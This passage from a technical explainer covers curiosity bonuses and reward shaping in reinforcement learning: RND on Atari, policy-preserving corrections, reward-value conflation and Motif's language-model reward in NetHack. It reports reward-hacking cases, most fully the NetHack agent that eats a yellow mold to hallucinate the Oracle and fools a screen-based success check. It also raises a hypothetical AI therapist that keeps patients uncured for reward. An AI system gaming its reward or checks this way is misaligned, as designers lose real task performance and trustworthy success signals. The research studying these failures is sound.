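The sum of task rewards stops at "game over" because otherwise the agent could find a reward near the start, deliberately lose, and collect the same reward again indefinitely. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 100 steps from the start and the agent dies as soon as it collects it. With a discount factor of 0.999, one trip has a discounted value of about 0.90. If the sum continued through every restart, the endless loop would have a value of about 9.5. A bonus is much harder to exploit this way, because each repetition makes the opening more familiar and the bonus smaller.

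Burda and colleagues foresaw this exploit and designed their training setup to avoid it, so they never report an agent using it. The training code's rule about "game over" can determine whether the best policy plays the game or keeps restarting it.

Counting the bonus past "game over" helped agents find more rooms but made little difference to their average score. Using two value heads did not help by itself, since a single head did slightly better when the returns for both game reward and bonus stopped at "game over".

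### Results with and without the score

Most runs used 128 copies of the game in parallel and lasted 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count agent's best run. In the first experiments, the agents trained on the bonus alone and consistently found more than half of the rooms, with one finding 21. An agent has to pick up keys and open doors to see new rooms, so four out of five runs in the best setting reached a top score of 6,700 without receiving the score as a reward. But they did not score consistently, since picking up a familiar key earned them almost no bonus.

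With the score included, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. The table compares average final scores on six games with sparse rewards. All three agents use the same learning algorithm, PPO:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Bonus for errors about the next screen | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
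| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three of six games. On Montezuma's Revenge, results varied a lot between runs because they depend heavily on a few early choices, such as whether to go left or right out of the first room. One long run visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500 points.

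Agents still rarely found the right strategy for using keys. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus for trying something new with a saved key was too small to offset the points lost by not using it.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed a habit in their agents that they called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed near things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

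Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The agent is in mid-air above a skull for only a moment, and a badly timed jump ends the attempt, so the predictor gets few examples and its error stays high. The predictor learns faster what it looks like to stand in an empty corridor, because the agent can do that indefinitely. A plot of the bonus over one episode supports this explanation, since many of the spikes came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

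The rest of the objective does little to discourage the habit. When no more points are within reach, the agent loses almost no task reward by dying, and the sum of future bonuses continues into the next game. Reducing β would not necessarily help. If every available action earns zero task reward, the agent maximises β·r_int, and the same behaviour is optimal at β = 0.5 and β = 0.005.

This behaviour would not be visible in a graph of the score. Repeatedly jumping over the skull doesn't change the score, so the curve goes flat, as it would if the agent were standing still or could not find the exit. The number of rooms visited would stay flat too. Burda and colleagues found the behaviour by watching the agent. They could also tell that it expected no more points, because they had a separate estimate of future task reward. An engineer who logs both heads could look for moments when V_E is close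 to zero and V_I is not, which a single combined estimate would hide.

The evidence is qualitative, since the paper doesn't report how many agents did this or for how long. Badia and Sprechmann's team later found that one version of their agent scored 15,200 on Pitfall! without an RND term and 9,400 with one. They suggest three possible reasons: the attraction to danger, the similarity of many rooms in Pitfall!, and the on-screen timer, which makes every screen look new.

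### A check on sixty games

Burda and colleagues changed several things at once, including the bonus, the value heads and the amount of training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues isolated the bonus in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). They added RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, trained each combination for 200 million frames, and compared them with ε-greedy exploration.

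On Montezuma's Revenge, the game used to tune each method, RND did no better than the two older pseudo-count bonuses. All three averaged close to 5,000 points, and ε-greedy did poorly. On the six other games with sparse rewards, none of the bonuses was visibly better than ε-greedy, which beat them all on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. After 50 million frames, for example, one of the pseudo-count bonuses had raised the score in Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 but cut the score in Robotank from 62.2 to 4.6.

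Further training didn't fix the bonuses' poor results. At a billion frames, only RND had continued to improve on Montezuma's Revenge. The most consistent gains across the suite came from NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights without changing the reward.

The study used RND's bonus formula without the other techniques in the RND paper. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges this and notes that some of those techniques were critical to RND's results. Taïga and colleagues also suggest that Rainbow may make a bonus partly redundant, because it replays rare and informative experiences more often. Even so, the study is good evidence that success on Montezuma's Revenge is a poor predictor of what a bonus will do in another game.

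### Choosing β

Taïga and colleagues chose β for each bonus by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best final score on Montezuma's Revenge. The best values were 0.1 and 0.0005 for the two pseudo-counts, 0.005 for ICM and 0.00005 for RND. These are not directly comparable, since each formula produces rewards of a different size. But the pseudo-count weighted at 0.0005 is nearly the same bonus that Bellemare and colleagues had weighted a hundred times higher, at 0.05, in the same game with a different learning algorithm and training set-up.

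They then repeated the search for RND and that pseudo-count on five other games, most of them easier to explore. For both bonuses, the best β was the lowest value they tried, so an even lower value, or no bonus at all, might have been better.

The scale of the task reward also matters. Multiplying every task reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no bonus, but when there is one, it cuts the bonus's relative weight to a tenth and may change the best policy. Badia and Sprechmann's team say that β depends on the scale of the task reward, and that different environments may need different values.

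Their agent, Never Give Up, was an attempt to avoid choosing a single value of β. Its bonus is approximately 1/√n, where n counts visits to similar states within the current episode. An RND term multiplies this by up to 5 when the state is also unusual over all of training. The count restarts with every episode, so the bonus never fades permanently. Badia and colleagues recognised that the bonus would always partly drive a policy trained on it, and that this exploratory behaviour "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore trained 32 policies in a single network, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. The network receives β as an input, and they set it to 0 for the final test.

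They still had to choose the maximum, so they tried 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 while also varying other settings, and kept the combination that beat the human benchmark in the most games out of eight. Scores were higher with 0.3 in Pitfall! and Private Eye, and with 0.2 in Solaris and Venture. Montezuma's Revenge scores were slightly higher with 0.5.

The effect of β on behaviour is clearest where they ran the same trained network with two different inputs. The first column of scores shows R2D2, a similar agent that never had a bonus:

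| Game | No bonus in training | Never Give Up, β = 0 | Never Give Up, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 19.6 | −9.7 |
| Boxing | 100 | 99.7 | 3.8 |
| Robotank | 142.4 | 9.1 | 24.9 |
| Ice Hockey | 85.1 | −4.1 | −0.5 |

In Pong and Boxing, the same network plays almost perfectly or badly depending on the bonus weight β. In Robotank and Ice Hockey, the network plays worse than an agent trained without a bonus, even when β is set to 0. Badia and colleagues suspect that what the shared network learns from the bonus interferes with the policy that is supposed to ignore it. They cite Ice Hockey as a game where exploring and scoring require nearly opposite behaviour.

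*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gave the two kinds of reward separate networks and stopped training all 32 policies equally. Each policy has its own β and discount factor. At the start of every episode, a bandit algorithm picks a policy based on the game scores each has recently earned. It can favour exploration early in training and move towards β = 0 later. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, up from 51 for Never Give Up.

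It needed an enormous amount of play to get there. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its score on Alien as about 3,100 after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. The method also depends on a score that covers everything the designer cares about. Jumping over skulls for an hour doesn't lower the score, so a bandit that compares scores has no basis for choosing a β that would prevent it.

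## When a bonus changes the best policy, and corrections that prevent it

Even a small bonus can change which policy is best, by the same arithmetic as for the television in the maze. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 is in a room. If it leaves, it receives a task reward of 10 on the third step, which is worth 10 × 0.99² ≈ 9.8 now. If it stays, it gets no task reward but collects a constant weighted bonus b at every step, worth b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b in total. The example ignores any bonuses outside the room. Staying becomes the best policy once b exceeds about 0.098, which is about 1% of the task reward.

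A bonus that fades does less damage. Suppose the n-th step in the room earns a bonus of 0.5/√n instead. Waiting one more step before leaving reduces the value of the task reward by 1%, or about 0.098, so the agent stays until the next bonus is smaller than that, which happens after about 26 steps. This delay lowers the task reward's value at the starting point from 9.8 to 7.5. The agent repeats the delay every episode if the step count restarts, but leaves immediately in later episodes if the count carries over.

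A designer could avoid this by keeping the bonus below 0.098, but calculating that threshold requires knowing how large the task reward is and how far away it is. In a sparse-reward problem, the agent explores partly to learn both.

### Rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of extra reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

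F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To prove that this is harmless, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change this number because it depends only on the starting state. The values of all policies shift by the same amount, so the set of optimal policies doesn't change. The same argument works from any starting state.

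Suppose the room in the example has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. If the agent stays, the bonus is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step, or −10 in total after discounting. If it leaves, the bonus is −10 on the first step and 0 afterwards. Staying is worth −10 and leaving is worth 9.8 − 10 = −0.2, so leaving is still better by 9.8.

Shaping of this kind can still make learning faster. Ng and his co-authors suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential. The potentials would then be 9.8 in the room, 9.9 one step outside it and 10 a step later. Every step on the way out earns a total reward of exactly 0, and every step of waiting earns -0.098, so the agent gets useful feedback on its first step instead of its third. A designer who already knew these values would not need to train the agent, but a rough guess at them may help.

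*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known failures of shaping without a potential. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal. It rode in circles, earning reward whenever it was getting closer, and never arrived. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated rapidly. Both agents could repeat the rewarded event endlessly because undoing it was not penalized. With a potential that rises towards the goal, the cycling agent would lose on one half of the circle what it gained on the other, apart from a small difference due to discounting.

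### Extending the theorem to curiosity

The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. Curiosity bonuses such as RND don't meet this requirement, because they also depend on the agent's training history.

Finite episodes cause a second problem. If a game ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. In 2017, Grzes solved this for ordinary potentials by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

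Forbes and colleagues worked out a more general condition. With any potential, however complicated, the extra rewards from step t onwards add up to

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

The optimal policies stay the same if the expected size of this amount doesn't depend on the action the agent takes at step t.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced one way to meet the condition, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its usual bonuses until the last step of the episode, when PBIM deducts all of them. The deduction for a bonus received k steps before the end is the bonus divided by γᵏ, so the two cancel after discounting. For example, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 received ten steps before the end leads to a deduction of 0.5/0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.55.

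A bonus that is always subtracted later is useful only because the agent takes a while to learn about the subtraction. Forbes and colleagues intend the bonuses to guide exploration early on, and expect the agent to learn later to ignore them where they conflict with the task. The method therefore depends on the agent being far from optimal for part of its training.

The large deduction at the end can also lead an agent to avoid places where episodes end, which often include the goal. A normalised version of PBIM reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so the final deduction averages zero.

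Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus. In the versions that Forbes and colleagues tested, the deduction comes D steps after the agent receives the bonus, or at the end of the episode if that is sooner. With D = 0, the agent gets no bonus, and with a very large D, GRM becomes PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM can reproduce every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies.

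Both methods assume that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Visit counts, prediction error and RND satisfy this assumption. Empowerment rewards are based on how much an agent's actions influence its future observations. Most of them violate the assumption, so the guarantee does not cover those.

### Results in DoorKey and Cliff Walking

In the DoorKey environment, an agent on an 8×8 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal to earn a reward of 1. Forbes and colleagues added a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of visits during the current episode to the same position with or without the key. As in Never Give Up, this bonus renews every episode.

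They also derived a simplified condition for when stalling pays. For a delay of one step, it is α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ, which is the same kind of comparison as in the room. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, such a delay never pays. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it pays until the agent has visited a square four times. The table shows how many steps the trained agents took per episode in these two settings, and how long training took in the second:

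| Reward | Steps per episode, α = 0.005 | Steps per episode, α = 0.025 | Training steps to converge, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | did not converge | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | did not converge | – |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
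| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

In the second setting, the agent needed a bonus to learn the task, but with the ordinary bonus it took 62 steps when about 36 were enough. PBIM reduced this to 51. The shorter route was also better under PBIM's own reward, but the agent had not learned it by the end of training. Forbes and colleagues suggest that PBIM may make it too hard for the agent to learn that pursuing the bonus is futile. GRM with a delay of ten steps did better, but they concede that it is not always easy to choose the right version for an environment. The unnormalised version with D = 1, which found the shortest routes here, did not converge when α was 0.02.

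In Cliff Walking, the agent must walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. This is easy without a bonus, so Forbes and colleagues used it to test whether their corrections would stop an unhelpful bonus from distracting the agent. They gave RND a large weight and a predictor that learned very slowly, so that its bonus would not fade. Without a bonus, the agent found the shortest route in about 500 episodes. With uncorrected RND, it took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and settled on a longer route. Only the agents with no bonus and those using GRM with D = 1 consistently learned the shortest route.

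In the first PBIM paper, neither the RND agent nor the agent with unnormalised PBIM ever reached the goal, while the agent with normalised PBIM matched the agent without a bonus. Both papers found that the bonus was distracting and that some corrections helped, but the first found that the bonus disrupted learning more severely.

### A harder test in Montezuma's Revenge

These corrections did much worse in a long game. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied them to RND in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents using PBIM never scored a point, because its deductions grow exponentially with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 23,000. GRM did best with a one-step delay, but still scored significantly less than uncorrected RND.

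The team's alternative, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only if it would change how an action compares with the agent's current policy, and does not require the bonuses to cancel. To check this, the agent keeps separate estimates of its future task reward and its future bonuses, as RND agents already do. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also slightly worse overall. If the action is at least as good on task reward alone, ADOPS raises the bonus, where necessary, until the action is at least as good overall.

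In the room example, with a bonus of 0.2 per step and an agent whose current policy is to leave, leaving now is worth 9.8. Waiting one step is worth 9.9, which is 9.7 in task reward plus the 0.2 bonus. ADOPS therefore cuts the bonus to just under 0.098. It would leave a bonus of 0.05 unchanged, because that could never make waiting the better choice. The agent can keep receiving such a bonus indefinitely, whereas PBIM would deduct it.

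ADOPS is less effective if the agent's current policy is to stay in the room forever. Staying is then worth 20 in bonuses and leaving is worth 9.8 in task reward. ADOPS adds 10.2 to the value of leaving, so the two options are only equal. But once the agent's policy is to leave, staying is strictly worse. The proof therefore assumes that a learning algorithm will not settle on a policy like staying when a small change leads to a policy that is never worse and sometimes strictly better. Forbes and colleagues consider this reasonable for any competent algorithm. The correction also depends on good value estimates, and an agent that has never found the exit has no experience from which to learn that leaving is worth 9.8.

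For this reason, they also tested ADOPES, which phases in the correction as the estimates improve. Every version of ADOPS scored higher than RND, but the difference was statistically significant only for ADOPES with the standard bonus weight (p = 0.038 over 20 runs). This evidence is modest because they tried several versions and used only one game.

### Turning the bonus down

The simplest way to remove a bonus's effect on the best policy is to phase out the bonus. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022, multiplies the extra reward by a factor ζ that starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 before training ends. In the room, a bonus that starts at 0.2 stops affecting the best policy once ζ falls below 0.49. Most designers don't know this threshold, so PIES lowers ζ to 0.

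Forbes and colleagues tested a version in Montezuma's Revenge whose bonus reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. From the halfway point, the agent was training on exactly the right objective, but this did not help it keep the skills it had learned with the bonus. The good early results may also mean that a smaller bonus would have been better from the start. ADOPES learned faster when they halved its bonus.

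Another approach is to adjust β during training instead of following a fixed schedule. EIPO, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2022, does this by treating the balance between the two rewards as a constrained optimisation problem. Forbes and colleagues describe it as raising β when the agent needs to explore and lowering it when exploration is unnecessary. But EIPO needs additional networks and computation, and there is no proof that it preserves the optimal policies.

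### A potential based on what the agent has learned

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to PBIM's final deduction because what an agent learns in one episode remains useful in the next. They use a Bayes-adaptive model, in which the agent starts with beliefs about which environments it might face, and its state includes everything it has observed so far. In this model, a learning algorithm is a policy, because it chooses each action based on the whole history. The best learning algorithm explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward.

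Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is how much its knowledge adds to that. Exploring an empty part of a maze gives the agent valuable information, because it has less left to search. A prediction-error bonus rewards this, but it also rewards watching random pictures on a television, which gives the agent nothing it can use.

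They also define potentials over the agent's history h instead of its physical state:

F = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1})

This works in meta-learning, where systems train learning algorithms. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only extra rewards of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm in every such problem.

For an ordinary agent learning a single task, the potential must also be bounded and never fall. If the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried out of 100, it can rise only 100 times, so the agent cannot keep earning reward by raising it. More generally, a bounded potential that never falls can rise by more than a small amount ε only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, the best policy under the shaped reward is less than ε worse than the true best policy.

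Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential made the agent try more levers, and the agent still learned to pull the right one every time. With a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

They also tested it in Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 point per step until it drives out of a valley. The car has to go up the opposite slope first to build momentum. When they rewarded the agent for the car's distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using that distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but did not help the agent learn, possibly because the agent loses reward when the car rolls back down. When they instead used the furthest distance the car had reached so far in training (with some smoothing), the agent learned to reach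 the goal sooner and did not exploit the reward.

Curiosity bonuses based on prediction error don't fit this scheme directly, because the error can go up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing the bonus with two potentials, one based on the errors of a fixed model and the other on the best accuracy the agent's model has achieved on a fixed set of examples. Watching the television could not raise that accuracy forever. They acknowledge that a bonus must be converted by hand, and the designer still has to decide what knowledge is worth measuring.

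### What the guarantees do not cover

These guarantees concern which policies are optimal, and a trained agent may not have found an optimal policy. Two agents trained on rewards with the same optimal policies can also learn very different behaviour, as the results in Montezuma's Revenge show.

When several policies are equally good at the task, a correction doesn't determine which one the agent learns. For example, some RND agents jumped back and forth over a skull when no more points were within reach. If jumping and standing still lead to the same future task reward, both are optimal. A perfect correction would keep both optimal, so an agent could still learn to jump.

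Other parts of the training system can also interfere with these corrections. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees hold under common features of deep reinforcement learning, including replay buffers and reward normalisation. A replay buffer stores old experience for the agent to reuse. If it stores bonuses calculated from an earlier potential, they may no longer cancel with the current ones. Clipping causes a similar problem. If a system limits every reward to between −1 and 1, PBIM's final deduction can never exceed 1, however many bonuses the agent has collected.

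Finally, the guarantees take the task reward as given. If that reward is wrong, a successful correction preserves the wrong optimal policy.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses one way a task reward can be wrong. People often want something only because it leads to something else, but a reward function may treat that intermediate step as valuable in itself. The paper calls this conflating reward with value. A state's reward is what is good about being there now, while its value also includes the rewards likely to follow.

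Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of -1, and reaches a goal state that gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of succeeding. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

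Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of +1 instead of −1. An agent that keeps returning to the goal then earns 101 per cycle, or about 0.99 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so staying is the best policy. Under the intended reward, it averages −1 per step, the worst possible result. As in the room, a reward 1% as large as the goal's is enough to stop the agent from going to the goal.

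Marklund and colleagues define the mistaken reward r̂ as a mixture of the true reward r and the optimal value V*:

r̂ = (1 − δ)r + δV*

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. Multiplying r̂ by a positive constant or adding a constant makes no difference. In the example, the intermediate state has a value of 97 relative to the common state, and the goal has a value of 99. Because the intermediate state's value is so high, a δ of just over 2% is enough to make the agent stay there, even though its true reward is −1. They prove more generally that, for any fixed degree of conflation, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

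This kind of mistake can arise when a system learns its reward function from human choices. Someone comparing two short clips of an agent may prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to success. If the learning method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, it will count the expected success as reward for the states shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, the learned reward is V* plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

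In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from people. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which is consistent with conflation.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem where the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often, but can easily stay in states that lead to them and are unrewarding in themselves. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might keep repeating that exercise, because a cured patient would no longer provide reward. But they proved the result about slight conflation only for the three-state example, and acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real settings.

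A curiosity bonus also rewards a means to an end, since the designer wants exploration only to help the agent find the task reward. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because novelty is not the same as V*, and a new state may lead to no task reward.

The same values do no harm when used as a potential. In the three-state example (without discounting), the agent earns 97 for entering the intermediate state, nothing for staying there, 2 for going on to the goal and −99 for returning to the start. These rewards sum to zero over a full cycle, so the agent gains nothing by waiting halfway. The shaped reward is then close to the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. As Marklund and colleagues note, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained on a learned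 approximation of it performed poorly.

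## Two acceptable rewards that combine badly in NetHack

A bonus for prediction error or novelty rewards new situations whether or not they are useful. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to reward useful ones by training a reward function on a language model's judgements about the dungeon game NetHack. With this reward added, their agent succeeded at a task on which no earlier agent had made progress without human demonstrations. It did so by eating a monster that causes hallucinations and then hallucinating the character it had to find.

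Motif's reward plays the same role in training as a curiosity bonus, but it is intrinsic only in a loose sense. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition it would be extrinsic, because it depends on what the game's messages mean.

### From pairs of messages to a trained agent

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon whose levels differ in every game, fights monsters, and starts over after dying. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Motif turns these messages into a reward in three phases.

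In the first phase, Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, compare 500,000 pairs of messages from games played by agents that were learning to maximise the score. They prompted the model to summarise NetHack, analyse the two messages in each pair, and pick the better one or neither. They also told it to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

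In the second phase, another neural network learns to give each message a value r that fits these choices. The probability that Llama 2 prefers message 1 to message 2 should be

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If the two messages have values of 2 and 1, for example, Llama 2 should pick the first one 73% of the time. The network's input includes only the message, not the map.

In the third phase, an agent plays the game and learns from a weighted sum of the two rewards:

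r = α₁·r_int + α₂·r_ext

Klissarov and colleagues set both weights to 0.1 when the task was to maximise the score. For tasks with sparse rewards, they raised α₂ to 10, which corresponds to β = 0.01, to push the agent towards the goal.

The agent doesn't receive r directly. After rescaling the values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the team applied a threshold and a count:

r_int = r/N³ if r ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

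The threshold ε is the median, so about half of the messages in the dataset give no reward. This removes some of the noise in Llama 2's choices, but it also removes penalties. For example, a message about kicking the agent's pet kitten got one of the lowest values, yet the agent receives no penalty when that message appears.

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 0.125 the second and 0.037 the third. However often it recurs, its total for one episode stays below 1.21, whereas the total from a 1/√n bonus grows without limit.

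The count matters because Motif often rewards a means to an end. Llama 2 prefers the message "The door opens." because there may be something useful behind the door, so the reward resembles a value function. Marklund and colleagues warn about a similar confusion of reward with value. Without the count, an agent could keep earning reward by opening the same door forever. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't let them use.

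### Better at the score than agents trained on the score

Agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. In Chauhan's interview *Pierluca D'Oro and Martin Klissarov on Motif and RLAIF*, D'Oro explained that Motif's reward is much easier to learn from because it immediately rewards actions that lead to points later. He attributed the result mostly to common sense, such as the idea that monsters are generally bad, and less to specialist knowledge of NetHack.

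The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because Llama 2 was prompted to favour a high score and the messages came from agents trained on the score. A prompt without hints about the game still produced a good reward, but a noticeably weaker one.

Agents trained on the score rushed down the stairs, where stronger monsters killed them. They also killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone survived longer, fought more, and killed the pet in 33.4% of games, though this figure varied a lot between runs. Klissarov and colleagues describe the Motif agents' behaviour as more aligned with how people play.

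Motif also helped with sparse rewards. In tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward alone, or with an RND bonus, never succeeded, while Motif agents made significant progress. The hardest task gave a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. An agent trained on both the task reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

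### Finding the Oracle on the first level

Klissarov and colleagues then looked at how the agent was succeeding, and found that it almost never went past the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. It survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. Other monsters now look like random creatures from elsewhere in the game.
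3. It stays next to another monster without attacking it.
4. The monster eventually takes on the appearance of the Oracle, and the environment records a success.

The success check uses only the screen. According to D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, it tests whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's symbol. D'Oro calls the agent's trick wireheading because the agent interferes with its own senses, on which the reward depends.

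In the comments on D'Oro's post, a NetHack player doubted that this could work so often. The game has about 385 types of monster, so a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle would require about 137 turns next to a monster, which a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive. One of the lead authors investigated and found a second trick. Pressing Enter changes the hallucinated monster without using game time, so the agent can keep pressing it until the Oracle appears without being attacked.

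The two rewards encouraged different parts of this routine. Messages about killing monsters were among those Motif scored highest, as were two prompts about eating a corpse, so the intrinsic reward probably encouraged the agent to kill the mold and eat it. It did not encourage the agent to spare the next monster, since another kill would have earned more intrinsic reward. Only the task reward, which was far larger, made sparing it worthwhile. With the weights above, finding the Oracle was worth 10 × 50 = 500, whereas a new message one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1.

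Klissarov and colleagues had also changed the game slightly. A fault in the environment prevented agents from eating most of the items they carried, so the team added an action that lets the agent eat one at random. They don't report whether the agent needed this action for its routine.

### A reworded prompt

The team then rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning much. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. They collected new preferences on the same pairs of messages, fitted a new reward and trained a new agent.

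On the score task, the change made no significant difference. On the Oracle task, the new agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. It did not use the hallucination trick, even though the success check still accepted a hallucinated Oracle.

This comparison covers only two prompts, so it doesn't show how often such a change would matter. It does show that a designer could not have predicted the difference from the prompts. The wording changed Llama 2's choices, which changed the values of messages and so changed what the agent practised early on. Similar scores on another task would not have revealed the difference either.

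Deliberate changes to the prompt had more predictable effects. Agents whose prompt favoured gold collected 106% more gold than agents whose prompt had no hints, and agents whose prompt favoured combat killed 150% more monsters. But the combat reward also raised the value of messages about attacking the agent's pet, which the default reward had discouraged.

An advantage of Motif's reward is that anyone can inspect it by ranking the messages by value and reading the list. Klissarov and colleagues did this and found that Llama 2 was biased towards longer messages. "It's a wall." was also highly valued, for no obvious reason. They would not have foreseen the Oracle problem from the list, though, because killing monsters and eating are ordinary things to do in NetHack.

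### The combination or the success check?

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour on their own. D'Oro reports that an agent trained only on the task reward never found the Oracle and learned nothing. An agent trained only on Motif's reward played sensibly but never found the Oracle either. Only the agent trained on both rewards learned to hallucinate the Oracle.

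Adding two harmless rewards can produce a harmful one. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C, and C is harmful. One reward gives 10 for A, nothing for B and 6 for C. The other gives nothing for A, 10 for B and 6 for C. An agent trained on either reward alone would avoid C, but an agent trained on the sum would choose it, because C gives 12 in total while A and B give 10 each.

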